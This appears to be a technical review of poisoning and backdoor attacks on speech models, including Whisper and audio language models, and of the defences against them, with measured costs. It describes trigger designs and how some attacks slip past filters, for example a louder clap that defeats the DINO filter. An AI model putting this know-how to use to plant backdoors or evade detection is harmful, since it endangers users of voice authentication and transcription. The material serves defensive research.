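# Defending speech models against poisoned training data and backdoors, and what the defences cost

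## How speech models are poisoned and how a defence is measured

Speech models are programs, today almost always neural networks, that take a sound recording and return information about it, such as which word a person spoke, a full transcript, or who the speaker is. A training procedure goes through thousands or millions of recordings, usually paired with the right answers, called labels, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers mostly match. Someone who can change part of this training data can therefore change the model, and data poisoning means doing so to make the trained model misbehave.

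A backdoor is a hidden rule in a model that changes its output when a chosen signal, called the trigger, is present and otherwise leaves it normal. A voice-controlled door with a backdoor might work faultlessly for a year and still open for anyone who plays a certain tone. Defenders can filter the training data, change how the model is trained, repair the finished model or screen its inputs. All of these have drawbacks, and a defence isn't useful if it removes the backdoor but ruins the model for ordinary users.

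### The systems at risk

The simplest target is spoken-command recognition, where a model picks one word from a short fixed list. The standard test collection, Google Speech Commands, holds about 105,000 one-second clips of 35 words, and the usual task uses ten commands plus the classes "silence" and "unknown word". Classification tasks like this dominate research on audio backdoors (Wang, Chen and colleagues, *STEP*, 2026). Transcription models such as OpenAI's Whisper are much larger and turn unrestricted speech into text, which another program may then act on.

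Two further tasks concern the voice itself. Speaker identification picks the speaker from a set of known people. Speaker verification checks a claim ("I am the account holder") by comparing a new recording with a stored voiceprint and accepting it if the similarity exceeds a threshold. In *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025) regard verification as the most security-critical speaker task because impersonators attack it directly. An identification system with no option to answer "none of these" assigns every impostor to one of the known people.

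### How an attacker gets in

According to *SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2026), attackers have opportunities because training a good speech model takes a great deal of audio and computing. Developers therefore use other people's datasets, pay an outside firm to do the training, or start from a pretrained model. The datasets can include recordings scraped from the web, where anyone can publish. An outside firm can alter both the data and the training procedure. A pretrained model may already contain a backdoor, in which case the developer never sees the poisoned recordings.

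The US standards agency NIST (2025) considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. The cases it documents are Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from whatever the public sent them. None of these is a speech system, and researchers know about poisoned speech models only from attacking their own.

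### General poisoning, targeted poisoning and backdoors

General poisoning makes a model worse at everything. It tends to need a lot of poisoned data. Kamel and colleagues describe one attack on speech models that requires poisoning at least 10% of the training data, and another that cut a voice-authentication system's accuracy from 69% to 14% with 20% poisoned. General poisoning is also easy to notice because ordinary accuracy collapses, but the developer may only find out after paying for the training run.

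Targeted poisoning changes a model's output for a few chosen inputs, for instance so that it mistakes one particular person for another, while barely affecting overall accuracy. Kamel and colleagues review an attack on speaker recognition that succeeded up to 90% of the time. The attacker altered 10% of the training data and half of the enrolment recordings, which the system used to build its voiceprints. Kamel and colleagues doubt that the attack would work in practice, because it assumed ten enrolment recordings per person and real systems take one to three.

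For a backdoor, the poisoned examples carry the trigger. Write *x* for a recording, *y* for its correct label, *G(x)* for the same recording with the trigger, and *t* for the answer the attacker wants. The backdoored model *F* then satisfies two conditions:

- *F(x) = y* for ordinary recordings
- *F(G(x)) = t* for triggered ones

Normal testing fails to find it because of the first condition. Some attackers don't aim for a particular *t* and accept any wrong answer.

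The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Xin and Lv compute it as *P/N*, where *P* is the number of poisoned examples and *N* is the size of the original set. If the attacker adds 100 poisoned clips to 1,000 clean ones, this formula gives 10%, although poisoned clips make up 9.1% of the enlarged set. Backdoors can work at far lower rates than general poisoning. One attack in the survey by Kamel and colleagues converted 1% of the training recordings to another voice and had a 99.94% success rate, though it failed when the voices in training and testing did not match.

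Poisoning attacks also differ in whether the labels are wrong. In changed-label poisoning, a clip of someone saying "stop" carries the label "go", and a person who listens to it will catch the mismatch. In correct-label poisoning (also called "clean-label"), the attacker alters only the sound, so the clip passes that check. Correct-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples, but they can be harder to filter out. NIST cites work on malware classifiers in which two standard data-filtering methods failed against correct-label poisoning.

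### What a trigger can be

The simplest trigger is an added sound. Early attacks used tones or meaningless noise, while *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (2026) uses sounds from nature and daily life, which can set off the backdoor without an attacker present. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024) ties environmental sounds to false phrases in Whisper's transcripts. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025), the triggers are clicks of varying loudness and position, and one model can hold triggers for up to 50 different speakers. Defenders can at least look for added sounds and try to remove them, but a trigger can also be a combination of sounds. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026) built a backdoor that responded to a beep followed by a bark, but not to either sound alone or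 to the two in reverse order, so a defender who tested suspicious sounds one at a time would miss it.

Inaudible tones, at roughly 18,000 to 22,000 hertz, sit at or above the upper edge of human hearing. A digital recording can only hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate. Much speech software works at 16,000 samples per second, so a system that filters and resamples its input to that rate removes everything above 8,000 hertz, including the trigger. Kamel and colleagues therefore list downsampling as a point of failure for these attacks. Downsampling is not a complete defence, however, because *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025) describes an attack that exploits distortion inside the microphone, which can leave traces of an ultrasonic signal in the range that the system keeps.

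Other triggers change the whole recording, such as its pitch or echo, rather than adding a separate sound, so a defender can't remove them by cutting out part of the recording. An attacker can imitate a room's echo by applying the room's impulse response, the pattern of reflections that follows a short click there. *Going In Style* (2022) used electric-guitar effects as triggers and reached up to 96% attack success across experiments with 444 trained models.

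Triggers that consist of a way of speaking are the hardest to separate from speech, and emotion, speed and accent have all been used. *Hidden in the Noise* (2025) attacks language models that take audio directly. A filter that isolates human speech cut the success of its noise triggers from about 89% to almost nothing, but speed triggers still worked more than 95% of the time on two of the models. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) used a particular person's natural voice as the trigger. In a medium-sized Whisper model, the backdoor fired on 90.2% of the target's recordings and on 1.7% of recordings by other speakers. The target sets it off just by talking, and the attacker needs no access to the microphone or the recording.

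Wang and colleagues reproduced seven attacks from these classes, each with 20% of the training data poisoned:

| Trigger | Class | Attack success rate | Loss of clean accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tone | Added sound | 99.2% | 0.52 |
| Environmental sound | Added sound | 100% | 0.52 |
| High-frequency tone | Inaudible tone | 100% | 0.99 |
| Music effect | Whole signal | 97.0% | 0.58 |
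| Room echo | Whole signal | 97.9% | 0.27 |
| Raised pitch masking a short sound | Whole signal and added sound | 95.8% | 1.05 |
| Emotional tone | Speaking style | 100% | 0.76 |

The last column matters most to a developer. A loss of a point or less is within the normal variation between training runs, so good results on clean recordings are no evidence that a model hasn't been poisoned. However, 20% is a generous share to allow the attacker. It may also make some defences look better than they are, because NIST says data filtering works better when the attacker controls a large share of the data.

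### Measuring a defence, with an invented example

Most experiments measure both clean accuracy, which is the share of untriggered inputs that the model gets right, and attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output.

Suppose a defender tests a spoken-command model on 1,000 clean recordings and 100 that contain the trigger. None of the 100 contains the word the attacker wants the model to output, since the model could then output it by recognising the speech correctly. The defender applies a defence and repeats the test.

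| | Before the defence | After the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean recordings recognised correctly | 950 of 1,000 | 925 of 1,000 |
| **Clean accuracy** | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| Triggered recordings giving the attacker's word | 98 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| **Attack success rate** | 98% | 6% |
| Triggered recordings recognised correctly | 2 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

The defence cuts the attack's success rate from 98% to 6% and worsens the model's performance by 2.5 points. As the bottom row shows, 24 of the triggered recordings produce neither the attacker's word nor the right one after the defence, so an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the system would still partly succeed. The test used only 100 recordings, so the true success rate after the defence could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%.

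Transcription needs another measure, because a transcript can be partly right. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript, and lower is better. If the 1,000 clean recordings contain 10,000 words and the model gets 600 wrong, leaves out 150 and inserts 50, the rate is 800/10,000, or 8%. If the defence raises the errors to 1,000, it has cost two points. (Extra words count, so the rate can exceed 100%.)

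When the attacker is not aiming for a particular output, attack success has to be measured by the word error rate on triggered recordings. The experiment then needs an untampered model as a control, because a trigger such as a background siren makes any model's transcription worse. Yun and colleagues played 204 triggered recordings through a loudspeaker one metre from a laptop's microphone. Their backdoored model had a word error rate of about 81%, while an untampered model had a rate of 25% on the same test. Only the difference, about 56 percentage points, is due to the backdoor, so a defence against backdoors should not be expected to remove the remaining errors.

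The usual measure for speaker verification is the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. A stricter threshold admits fewer impostors but rejects more genuine account holders. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 clean recordings come from account holders and 500 from impostors. If, at some threshold, the system rejects 20 of the account holders' recordings and accepts 20 of the impostors', the equal error rate is 4%. If the defence raises both counts to 30, the rate is 6%. This calculation excludes the triggered recordings, which would be 100 impostor attempts with the trigger playing. The attack success rate is the share of those attempts that the system accepts.

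Researchers also report an equal error rate for detectors of triggered recordings. Here, a false rejection is a clean recording that the detector flags. A detector with an equal error rate of 5% would miss 5 of the 100 triggered recordings and flag 50 of the 1,000 clean ones.

### Why methods made for images may not carry over

Most defences began in image recognition. NIST notes that they were mostly designed for one kind of network and fixed trigger patterns. *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that fine-pruning, a standard repair for image models, fails against most audio backdoors.

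One reason is how the trigger combines with the content. In the classic image attack, a small patch replaces the pixels beneath it, so a defender who finds the patch can cover it and lose only a corner of the picture. A sound trigger is added to the speech, so deleting the second in which a siren sounds also deletes the words spoken during it. Separating the two by frequency can work if the trigger stays in bands that speech hardly uses, as Xin and Lv expect most attackers' triggers to do. A tone may stay in those bands, but an angry voice has no frequency band separate from the speech.

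Preprocessing is the other problem. SCALE-UP, a detector from image research, multiplies the input by several factors and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously stable. Many audio models begin by normalising each recording, for example by dividing it by its own peak level. Doubling the volume also doubles the peak, so the model receives the same numbers as before and the test can't detect anything. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, SCALE-UP did no better than chance on all seven attacks. On a speaker-verification system without this normalising step, it scored above 98%, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation of triggered from clean recordings.

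NEO, another image-derived detector, blanks out short pieces of the input to see whether the answer changes. Wang and colleagues attribute its chance-level results to triggers that cover the whole recording. That fits the echo, the music effect and the emotional voice, but not the fixed tone or the environmental sound, on which NEO did equally badly. Some image methods do transfer to speech. STRIP, which mixes other recordings into the input, scored 99.97% on the fixed tone and 76% on room echo. A defender therefore can't tell whether an image result will hold for speech without knowing the type of trigger and the preprocessing.

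### Where a defender can act

A defender's options depend on what they have access to. Someone with the training audio and labels can search them for poisoned recordings before training starts. A company that buys a finished model can't do this because it doesn't have that data.

A developer who controls training can instead change the procedure so that poisoned examples have less influence, without having to find them. One way is to train several models on separate portions of the data and combine their outputs by vote. This approach requires both the data and the means to run the training.

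A developer who has only the finished weights, such as one who downloaded the model, can still repair it by setting some of its neurons to zero (pruning) or by training it further (fine-tuning). Both repairs require recordings that the developer has good reason to believe are clean, and these may be scarce after a poisoning incident.

The defender with the least access is a customer who can only send recordings to a model and read its answers. This customer cannot remove a backdoor but can check each incoming recording. Xin and Lv assume this kind of defender, who has a few clean samples but cannot see the model's design or weights. Wang and colleagues assume the defender gets even less information from the answers. The service returns only a label, without confidence scores, so the defender cannot use methods such as STRIP that need those scores.

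Papers often call these positions white-box, grey-box and black-box, but they don't always use the terms in the same way. Wang and colleagues use "grey-box" for an attacker who can only poison data, and for a defender who can see the inside of the model but not its training data. In the survey by Kamel and colleagues, a grey-box attacker sees confidence scores but not the model's internals. It is therefore safer to ask exactly what an attacker or defender can see and change.

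### What a defence can cost

Lost accuracy is the drawback of defences that papers report most readily. It can appear as lower clean accuracy, a higher word error rate or a higher equal error rate, and it affects every user even if no one ever attacks the model. NIST notes that differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any single example, offers some protection against targeted poisoning but may make models less accurate.

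The need for clean data is easier to overlook. A run-time check may need only a few trusted recordings, but retraining a transcription model can take many hours of speech that someone has transcribed and vouched for. A developer with that much trustworthy data could perhaps have trained the model on it in the first place.

Some defences need a large amount of computing once, while others need extra computing for every recording. One way to inspect a finished model is to train a second model to tell backdoored networks from clean ones, but NIST warns that this requires training thousands of example networks first. The detector by Wang and colleagues needs no retraining, but it runs the model on 11 distorted versions of each recording and 15 mixtures of it with other speech, so checking one spoken command takes 26 extra runs. A defender can do these runs in parallel to limit the delay, but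 the total amount of computing stays the same. Delay should be measured separately, because a pause that nobody minds in overnight transcription is a nuisance in a car.

A screening system that refuses every suspicious recording can also turn away legitimate users, because harmless noises in their kitchens and cars may seem suspicious. Xin and Lv object that these refusals erode users' confidence, and they prefer to clean the suspicious recording and let the model answer. However, cleaning can also damage the speech and lead to some wrong answers.

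## Filtering poisoned recordings out of the training data

The simplest way to find poisoned recordings is to listen to every clip and compare it with its label. The training portion of Google Speech Commands has 85,511 clips, which one person could play in about 24 hours. Listening can catch changed-label poisoning but not correct-label poisoning, and nobody can do it for the thousands of hours of speech used to train a large transcription model.

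Outlier detection automates the search by learning what normal examples look like and removing the examples that differ most from them. It becomes much less effective without a trusted clean set to learn from, as Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) point out in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*.

Influence analysis measures how much each training example affects the finished model. The direct way is to retrain the model once for every example, leaving that example out. Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks*, needed about an hour on one graphics card to train and test two spoken-command models. At half an hour per model, retraining for each of the 85,511 clips would take nearly five years. Faster approximations exist, but Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures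 in Backdoor Attacks*, say that these don't directly apply to backdoors. The approximations trace a model's mistakes back to the examples responsible, and a defender without the trigger can't provoke the backdoor's mistakes.

### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

Two methods from image research need neither a trusted clean set nor thousands of training runs. In both, the defender trains a model on the suspect data, backdoor included, and then examines the model's representation of each training example. A neural network processes a recording in layers, each of which turns its input into a new list of numbers. The representation is the list produced shortly before the final answer, and it reflects what the network has learned to use for choosing a label.

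Activation clustering, the method of Chen and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the output of the last hidden layer, just before the answer.
3. Sort these outputs by label and compress each one to ten numbers.
4. Split the examples under each label into two groups with k-means. This algorithm places *k* centre points (here two), assigns each example to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
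5. Decide whether one of the two groups is poison.

The last step is necessary because k-means produces two groups even from clean data. One clue is the size of the groups. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, clean labels usually split roughly in half and at worst 70 to 30, while poisoned examples formed a small group of their own. Another clue is the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are. Clean labels scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned ones at least 0.15, but two of the ten poisoned labels scored 0.10 and 0.09. The most reliable test was to retrain the model without the suspicious group and check whether the new model gave the removed examples the same label they had in the training data. It usually did for clean examples and hardly ever for poisoned ones, but the test requires another training run.

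On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the network's representations of the examples sorted nearly 100% of them correctly. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, so the high accuracy depended on using the network's representation.

Spectral signatures, the method of Tran and colleagues, replaces the two groups with a score for each example. The defender again trains on the untrusted data and takes the examples of one label at a time. Write *R(x)* for the representation of example *x* and *m* for the average representation under that label. The defender subtracts *m* from every *R(x)* and finds the direction *v* in which the results vary most. The score is then

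score(*x*) = ((*R(x)* − *m*) · *v*)²

which is large for examples that lie far from the average along *v*. If a cluster of poisoned examples sits off to one side, it stretches the data in its own direction, so *v* tends to point towards it. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples under each label and retrains from scratch.

The method removes 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects, so it discards some clean examples even when it catches all the poisoned ones. Tran and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 images for each of ten labels. If the defender allows for 250 poisoned images, the method removes 375 per label, or 3,750 in all. At least 3,500 of those are clean, which is 7% of the original set. In these tests, accuracy on clean images stayed at about 92 to 93%, and in most cases triggered images fooled the retrained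 model about as rarely as they fooled a model that had never been trained on poisoned data.

### Poison that does not stand apart

Both methods assume that poisoned and clean examples with the same label lie apart in the model's representation. This assumption is reasonable. If an attacker adds a clap to a recording of "bed" and labels it "left", the network has to use the clap to predict "left", whereas it recognises a genuine "left" from the speech.

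Tran and colleagues' method can reliably separate a label's poisoned examples from its clean ones if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6*σ²/ε*. Here *ε* is the poisoned share of the label's examples, which must be below one half, and *σ²* is an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction. A distance of about 11*σ* is enough when 5% of the examples are poisoned, and about 24*σ* is enough when 1% are. Smaller distances may also be enough, and Tran and colleagues did not try to tighten the bound, but it shows why a small amount of poison is harder to find than a large amount.

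An attacker can also choose poison that lies close to the clean data. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the spectral signatures defence searched 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and was set to remove 135. For most pairs of image classes, none of the 135 was poisoned, even though the experimenters had specified which class to search. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and clean samples separate poorly when the trigger is a single pixel. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), the silhouette scores of clean sets and sets that mixed clean and triggered samples overlapped so much that some clean sets looked more suspicious than the mixed ones. Researchers have since found poisoned samples that don't separate from clean ones in speech language models either.

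### Clustering speech without using the labels

Thebaud and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University built a filter for speech that learns a representation from the sound alone, so it doesn't train on labels the attacker may have changed. It then looks for clips whose labels differ from those of their neighbours in that representation.

The representation comes from DINO, short for "distillation with no labels". DINO trains two networks, a student and a teacher, on versions of the same clip with different noise and echo added. The student learns to match the output of the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's, so neither network needs labelled data. To match the teacher, the student has to pick up on what the two versions have in common, which is mainly the speech.

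The filter then works in two passes. In the first, k-means sorts all the clips into 1,000 clusters, about 86 clips each on average, and the filter discards every clip whose label differs from the most common one in its cluster. The second pass uses linear discriminant analysis, which finds the combinations of numbers that best separate labelled groups. The defender fits it to the remaining clips, applies it to all the original clips, including the discarded ones, and repeats the clustering and filtering.

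In an invented example, a cluster contains 12 clips, all of words outside the command list or of speech that sounds like them. Eight are labelled "unknown word". Three more are also unknown words, but an attacker has added a quiet clap to them and changed their labels to "left". The last is a mumbled but genuine "go". "Unknown word" wins the vote, so the filter keeps those eight clips and discards the other four. This removes all the poison, but also one of the nine clean clips. In the second pass, the mumbled "go" may land among other recordings of "go" and be kept.

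If the clap is so loud that it dominates the representation, the poisoned clips may form a separate cluster, with ten clips labelled "left" and perhaps two clean clips of other words that happen to contain a bang. Because "left" is the majority label, the filter keeps all ten poisoned clips and removes the two clean ones.

The vote also misses poisoned clips with correct labels, because their labels match those of neighbouring clips. It needs a short list of possible labels, which a transcription dataset doesn't have.

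### The test on spoken commands

Thebaud and colleagues tested the filter on Speech Commands with 12 classes, using a ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image network, trained on pictures of the sound's frequencies over time. The attacker added a clap at a tenth of its normal volume to 10% of the clips in the "unknown word" class and changed their labels to "left", which poisoned 5,407 clips, or 6.3% of the training set. The researchers also tested a perfect filter, which requires already knowing which clips are poisoned, and a filter that discarded 30% of the clips at random.

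| Filter | Attack success rate | Accuracy, including triggered clips | Poison removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.75% | 86.91% | 0% | 0% |
| Perfect | 0.25% | 94.89% | 100% | 0% |
| Random | 99.51% | 86.03% | 29.78% | 30.04% |
| Activation clustering | 99.26% | 85.28% | 4.23% | 24.39% |
| Spectral signatures | 99.51% | 70.84% | 70.27% | 43.29% |
| DINO, first pass only | 1.72% | 93.64% | 99.57% | 7.42% |
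| DINO, both passes | 0.25% | 91.37% | 99.72% | 5.50% |

Activation clustering did worse than chance, discarding nearly a quarter of the clean clips but only 4% of the poisoned ones. Spectral signatures removed 70% of the poisoned clips, but about 1,600 remained and the backdoor worked as well as it did without filtering. The full DINO method left about 15 poisoned clips, and the attack success rate was the same as with a perfect filter.

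Thebaud and colleagues suggest that the two image methods failed because a sound trigger overlaps the speech. They also suspect that there was too much poison, and the class sizes support this second explanation. The training set has only 3,577 genuine recordings of "left", so after the attack about 60% of the clips with that label were poisoned. The theory behind spectral signatures requires less than half of the class to be poisoned, and activation clustering's size and silhouette tests treat the smaller group as the poison. The comparison therefore tested both methods under conditions they were not designed for, and they might do better in speech against an attacker who poisons fewer clips.

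Poisoned clips were easier for the DINO filter to detect because it compares each clip with all the clips that sound like it, whatever their labels. Only a tenth of the unknown words were poisoned, so clean clips outnumbered poisoned ones nine to one among those similar-sounding clips. An attacker who could poison most of a class might defeat the filter, because poisoned clips would then be the majority.

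The accuracy column covers all 4,980 test clips, including 408 that carried the trigger, all from the "unknown word" class. The undefended model got nearly all of the triggered clips wrong, which lowered its score by about eight points. On the ordinary clips alone, it scored about 94.6%, just like a model trained on clean data. So the rise from 86.91% to 91.37% after filtering does not mean that the filter improved the model for ordinary users. The filtered model scored 3.5 points below the one with the perfect filter, and we can't tell from the combined figure how many of the extra errors were on ordinary clips.

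The filter's side effects are easier to measure on a dataset with no poison. There, it discarded 5.45% of the clips, and accuracy fell from 94.56% to 93.76%, or about 40 more errors in 4,980 clips. That drop is not much larger than the random variation between models, which had a standard deviation of 0.57 points in a related experiment with ten different filtered sets.

Filtering requires extra computation before the defender can train the model that recognises commands. The defender first has to train DINO for 70 epochs (passes through the data) and then cluster the whole set twice.

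### Where the DINO filter failed

About two thirds of the clips the filter discarded had the label "left". Thebaud and colleagues therefore tried a version that assumes the attacker has targeted a single label and removes suspicious clips only from the label with the clearest signs of poisoning. Against the original attack, this cut the loss of clean data from 5.50% to 0.26%. They then tested both versions of the filter against variations of the attack. The poison-removal figures below are for the version that filters all labels.

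| Attack | Poison removed | Attack success, all labels filtered | Attack success, one label filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original quiet clap | 99.72% | 0.25% | 5.15% |
| Even quieter clap | 99.82% | 0.49% | 0.00% |
| Clap at half volume | 0.02% | 99.51% | 100% |
| Whistle | 99.82% | 1.23% | 1.47% |
| Music throughout the clip | 98.61% | 20.83% | 31.62% |
| Dog bark | 97.56% | 22.06% | 25.25% |
| Target changed to "on" | 99.80% | 7.60% | 36.03% |
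| Poison taken from the word "no" | 99.68% | 0.25% | 97.53% |

With the clap at half volume, the filter removed only about one of the 5,407 poisoned clips, probably because the clap had become the most noticeable thing the clips had in common, as in the second invented cluster. A person listening to a sample of the clips labelled "left" would notice the claps, so even a brief manual check would complement the automatic filter.

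One-label filtering failed when the poison came from a small class. There are only 3,130 recordings of "no", so the attacker altered about 313. With so few poisoned clips to discard, a different label looked more suspicious, and the filter searched that one and left all the poison in place. When the attacker moved the same number of clips from "no" to "on", the filter chose the right label, and attack success was 0.25%. This version saves clean data, but it can remove the poison only if it picks the right label.

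The results for music and the dog bark show that a backdoor needs few poisoned clips. After the filter removed 97.56% of the barking clips, about 130 remained, and the attack still worked more than a fifth of the time. Thebaud and colleagues found that a few dozen poisoned clips were enough to raise the attack success rate sharply. The share of poisoned clips removed is therefore a poor measure of a filter unless the number left is close to zero.

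### Detecting another person's voice in an account

Voice authentication needs a different kind of filter, because the poison may be an ordinary recording of the wrong person. Li, Baird and Lin (2022), in *Defend Data Poisoning Attacks on Voice Authentication*, devised the attack on enrolment recordings mentioned earlier, in which the attacker's voice replaces half of a victim's recordings so that both people can log in. This attack has no trigger for a filter to detect. Clustering doesn't work either, because speaker models are trained to give similar representations to all the recordings in one account, even if they come from two people. When Li and colleagues plotted the representations from 1,116 accounts, the attacked and normal ones were thoroughly mixed.

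The Guardian detector is a small neural network trained on simulated attacks to recognise accounts with two voices. A speaker model called Deep Speaker first turns each recording into 512 numbers. The Guardian then takes ten random pairs of recordings from one account. For each pair, it arranges the numbers in alternating rows of a 32-by-32 grid and estimates the probability that the account has been attacked. A nearest-neighbour step compares the ten probabilities with those of known accounts and classifies the account by majority vote among the 11 most similar.

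The training data for this detector takes a lot of work to produce. Only 5% of accounts in the simulation were attacked, so a detector trained on them directly saw too few examples of attacks and found only 26.6% of attacked accounts. To get more examples, Li and colleagues trained four Deep Speaker models, each with different victims, and pooled the attacked accounts. Detection rose to 95.2%, but the share of normal accounts wrongly flagged also rose, from 0.6% to 5.7%.

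These results are for LibriSpeech, a collection of fairly clean audiobook recordings. Two conventional outlier detectors found 75% and 58% of the attacked accounts, but they also flagged nearly half of the normal ones. On VoxCeleb, which has much more background noise, the Guardian found 83.1% of attacked accounts and flagged 13.5% of normal ones. It found only 27% of attackers whose voices were extremely close to their victims' by one measure of similarity, and 60% by another. It found 13.6% of attackers who used a cloned version of the victim's voice. Li and colleagues recommend pairing the Guardian with a separate detector of fake voices, which caught 93.9% of the clones but only 5% of the attacks with real voices.

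Even going by the LibriSpeech figures, the Guardian would create a lot of manual work. If 50 of 1,000 accounts were under attack, it would detect about 48 and wrongly flag about 54 others. Li and colleagues propose suspending registration for flagged users while an expert investigates, so most of those delayed would have done nothing wrong.

Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Voice Authentication Applications Against Targeted Data Poisoning*, rebuilt the Guardian and reported much lower detection rates than its inventors had. They tested it on LibriSpeech with 5% of accounts attacked. The network stage identified 55% of the attacked cases, and the final vote identified only 36%. However, they also kept the attacked share at 5% in the training data, and the Guardian had already done badly without balanced data in its inventors' own tests. The lower rates may mostly show how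 much the detector depends on balancing the data.

Mohammadi and colleagues made their own version, also a convolutional network followed by a nearest-neighbour vote. They changed both stages to stop the many normal accounts from dominating the training. The network stage identified 92% of attacked cases, but the final vote, which decides what happens to an account, identified 68 to 70%. Detection rose to 99% when only 0.1% of users were attackers, but that is about two people, whose voices appeared repeatedly in the victims' accounts, so the detector may have learned to recognise those two. Kamel and colleagues also question the scenario, since it assumes that an attacker can insert recordings under the victim's name, whereas many companies train their speaker models offline and keep users' recordings out of the training data.

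In a follow-up, *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems*, Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues (2025) added protection against a backdoor. Their system first scores each recording on its pitch and high-frequency energy, and checks for short, high beeps. A convolutional network then classifies accounts as legitimate, attacked or triggered. In the test, 5% of accounts contained another person's voice and another 5% contained a trigger that combined raised pitch with a high-pitched sound.

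The system detected 95% of the accounts containing another person's voice on LibriSpeech, 94% on VoxCeleb and 93% on the two combined. Of the accounts it labelled as attacked, 24% on LibriSpeech and 32% on VoxCeleb were false alarms. With the defence, the backdoor's success rate was 4.17% on LibriSpeech, 11.11% on VoxCeleb and 15.22% on the two combined. Mohammadi and colleagues compare this with 95 to 100% without a defence, but that figure comes from an earlier study of one-second spoken commands, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

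The scoring step takes four to six seconds per user, which is tolerable during registration, and it doesn't require retraining the speaker model. Its main weakness is that it looks for one known type of trigger. An attacker who used room echo instead would have no reason to raise the pitch or add a beep. Unusual voices and background noise can also raise the score. Among about 2,200 LibriSpeech accounts, the scoring step wrongly flagged 30 and set aside another 112, most of them legitimate, for manual review.

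## Training so that poisoned examples have less influence

A filter that misses a few dozen poisoned clips may leave the backdoor working, as the dog-bark test showed, so a developer may also want to change the training procedure. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 backdoor defences, 33% of which act during training. Researchers tested over 73% of the 183 on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images, so much of the evidence for these methods comes from images rather than speech.

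The methods below all alter the same training process. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the labelled answer a low probability and close to zero when that probability is close to one. For each batch of recordings, the computer calculates the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way.

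### Unlearning what the model learns too fast

A backdoor is usually easier to learn than the real task. "Clap means left" is one simple rule, while recognising "left" from many different speakers takes much more training. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, trained an image model on nine kinds of poisoned data, and each time the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. For six of the nine, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data.

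Their method uses this difference in speed to find some of the poison, and then trains the model to do the opposite of what the poison teaches:

1. Train for 20 epochs, but whenever an example's loss falls below 0.5, reverse the training step so that the loss rises again. (A loss of 0.5 means that the model gives the labelled answer a probability of about 61%.) Clean examples hover around this level, while poisoned ones tend to fall straight through it.
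2. Set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
3. Train for another 80 epochs to reduce (average loss on the remaining examples) − (average loss on the isolated examples). The minus sign makes the model worse at giving the isolated examples their labels.

If applied to the spoken-command attack of Thebaud and colleagues, which poisoned 5,407 of 85,511 clips, the method would isolate 855 clips. Even if all 855 were poisoned, deleting them would achieve little, because the model would still learn the backdoor from the 4,552 poisoned clips left in the training data. Unlearning them can work because all the poisoned clips follow the same rule, so training the model against that rule on a small sample can cancel the effect of the rest.

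On CIFAR-10, the method cut the average success rate of ten attacks from 97.73% to 7.69%. With no poison in the training data, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 89.12% to 88.41%. It remained effective at 50% poisoning, but at 70% two of the four attacks tested still succeeded more than 60% of the time.

The results in speech are much worse. *BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the same method on all 35 words of Speech Commands, using a small five-layer network and poisoning 10% of the data. It repeated the test after adding random noise to a quarter of the recordings to imitate poor-quality data.

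| Trigger | Noise added | Clean accuracy, before → after | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound mixed into part of the clip | No | 89.64% → 81.12% | 95.64% → 93.52% |
| Sound mixed into part of the clip | Yes | 87.99% → 27.81% | 95.72% → 0.02% |
| Sound mixed into the whole clip | No | 88.58% → 4.42% | 91.85% → 25.81% |
| Sound mixed into the whole clip | Yes | 87.53% → 33.32% | 91.92% → 17.37% |
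| Guitar effect | No | 89.67% → 27.01% | 93.61% → 99.17% |
| Guitar effect | Yes | 87.16% → 43.18% | 93.65% → 65.96% |

Attack success fell below 30% only in models that had become useless. One had an accuracy of 4.42%, close to the 2.9% expected from guessing among 35 words. With the guitar effect and no added noise, the method destroyed the model's ability to recognise speech but left the backdoor intact. It also failed to identify the poisoned clips in a fourth attack, which used ultrasound.

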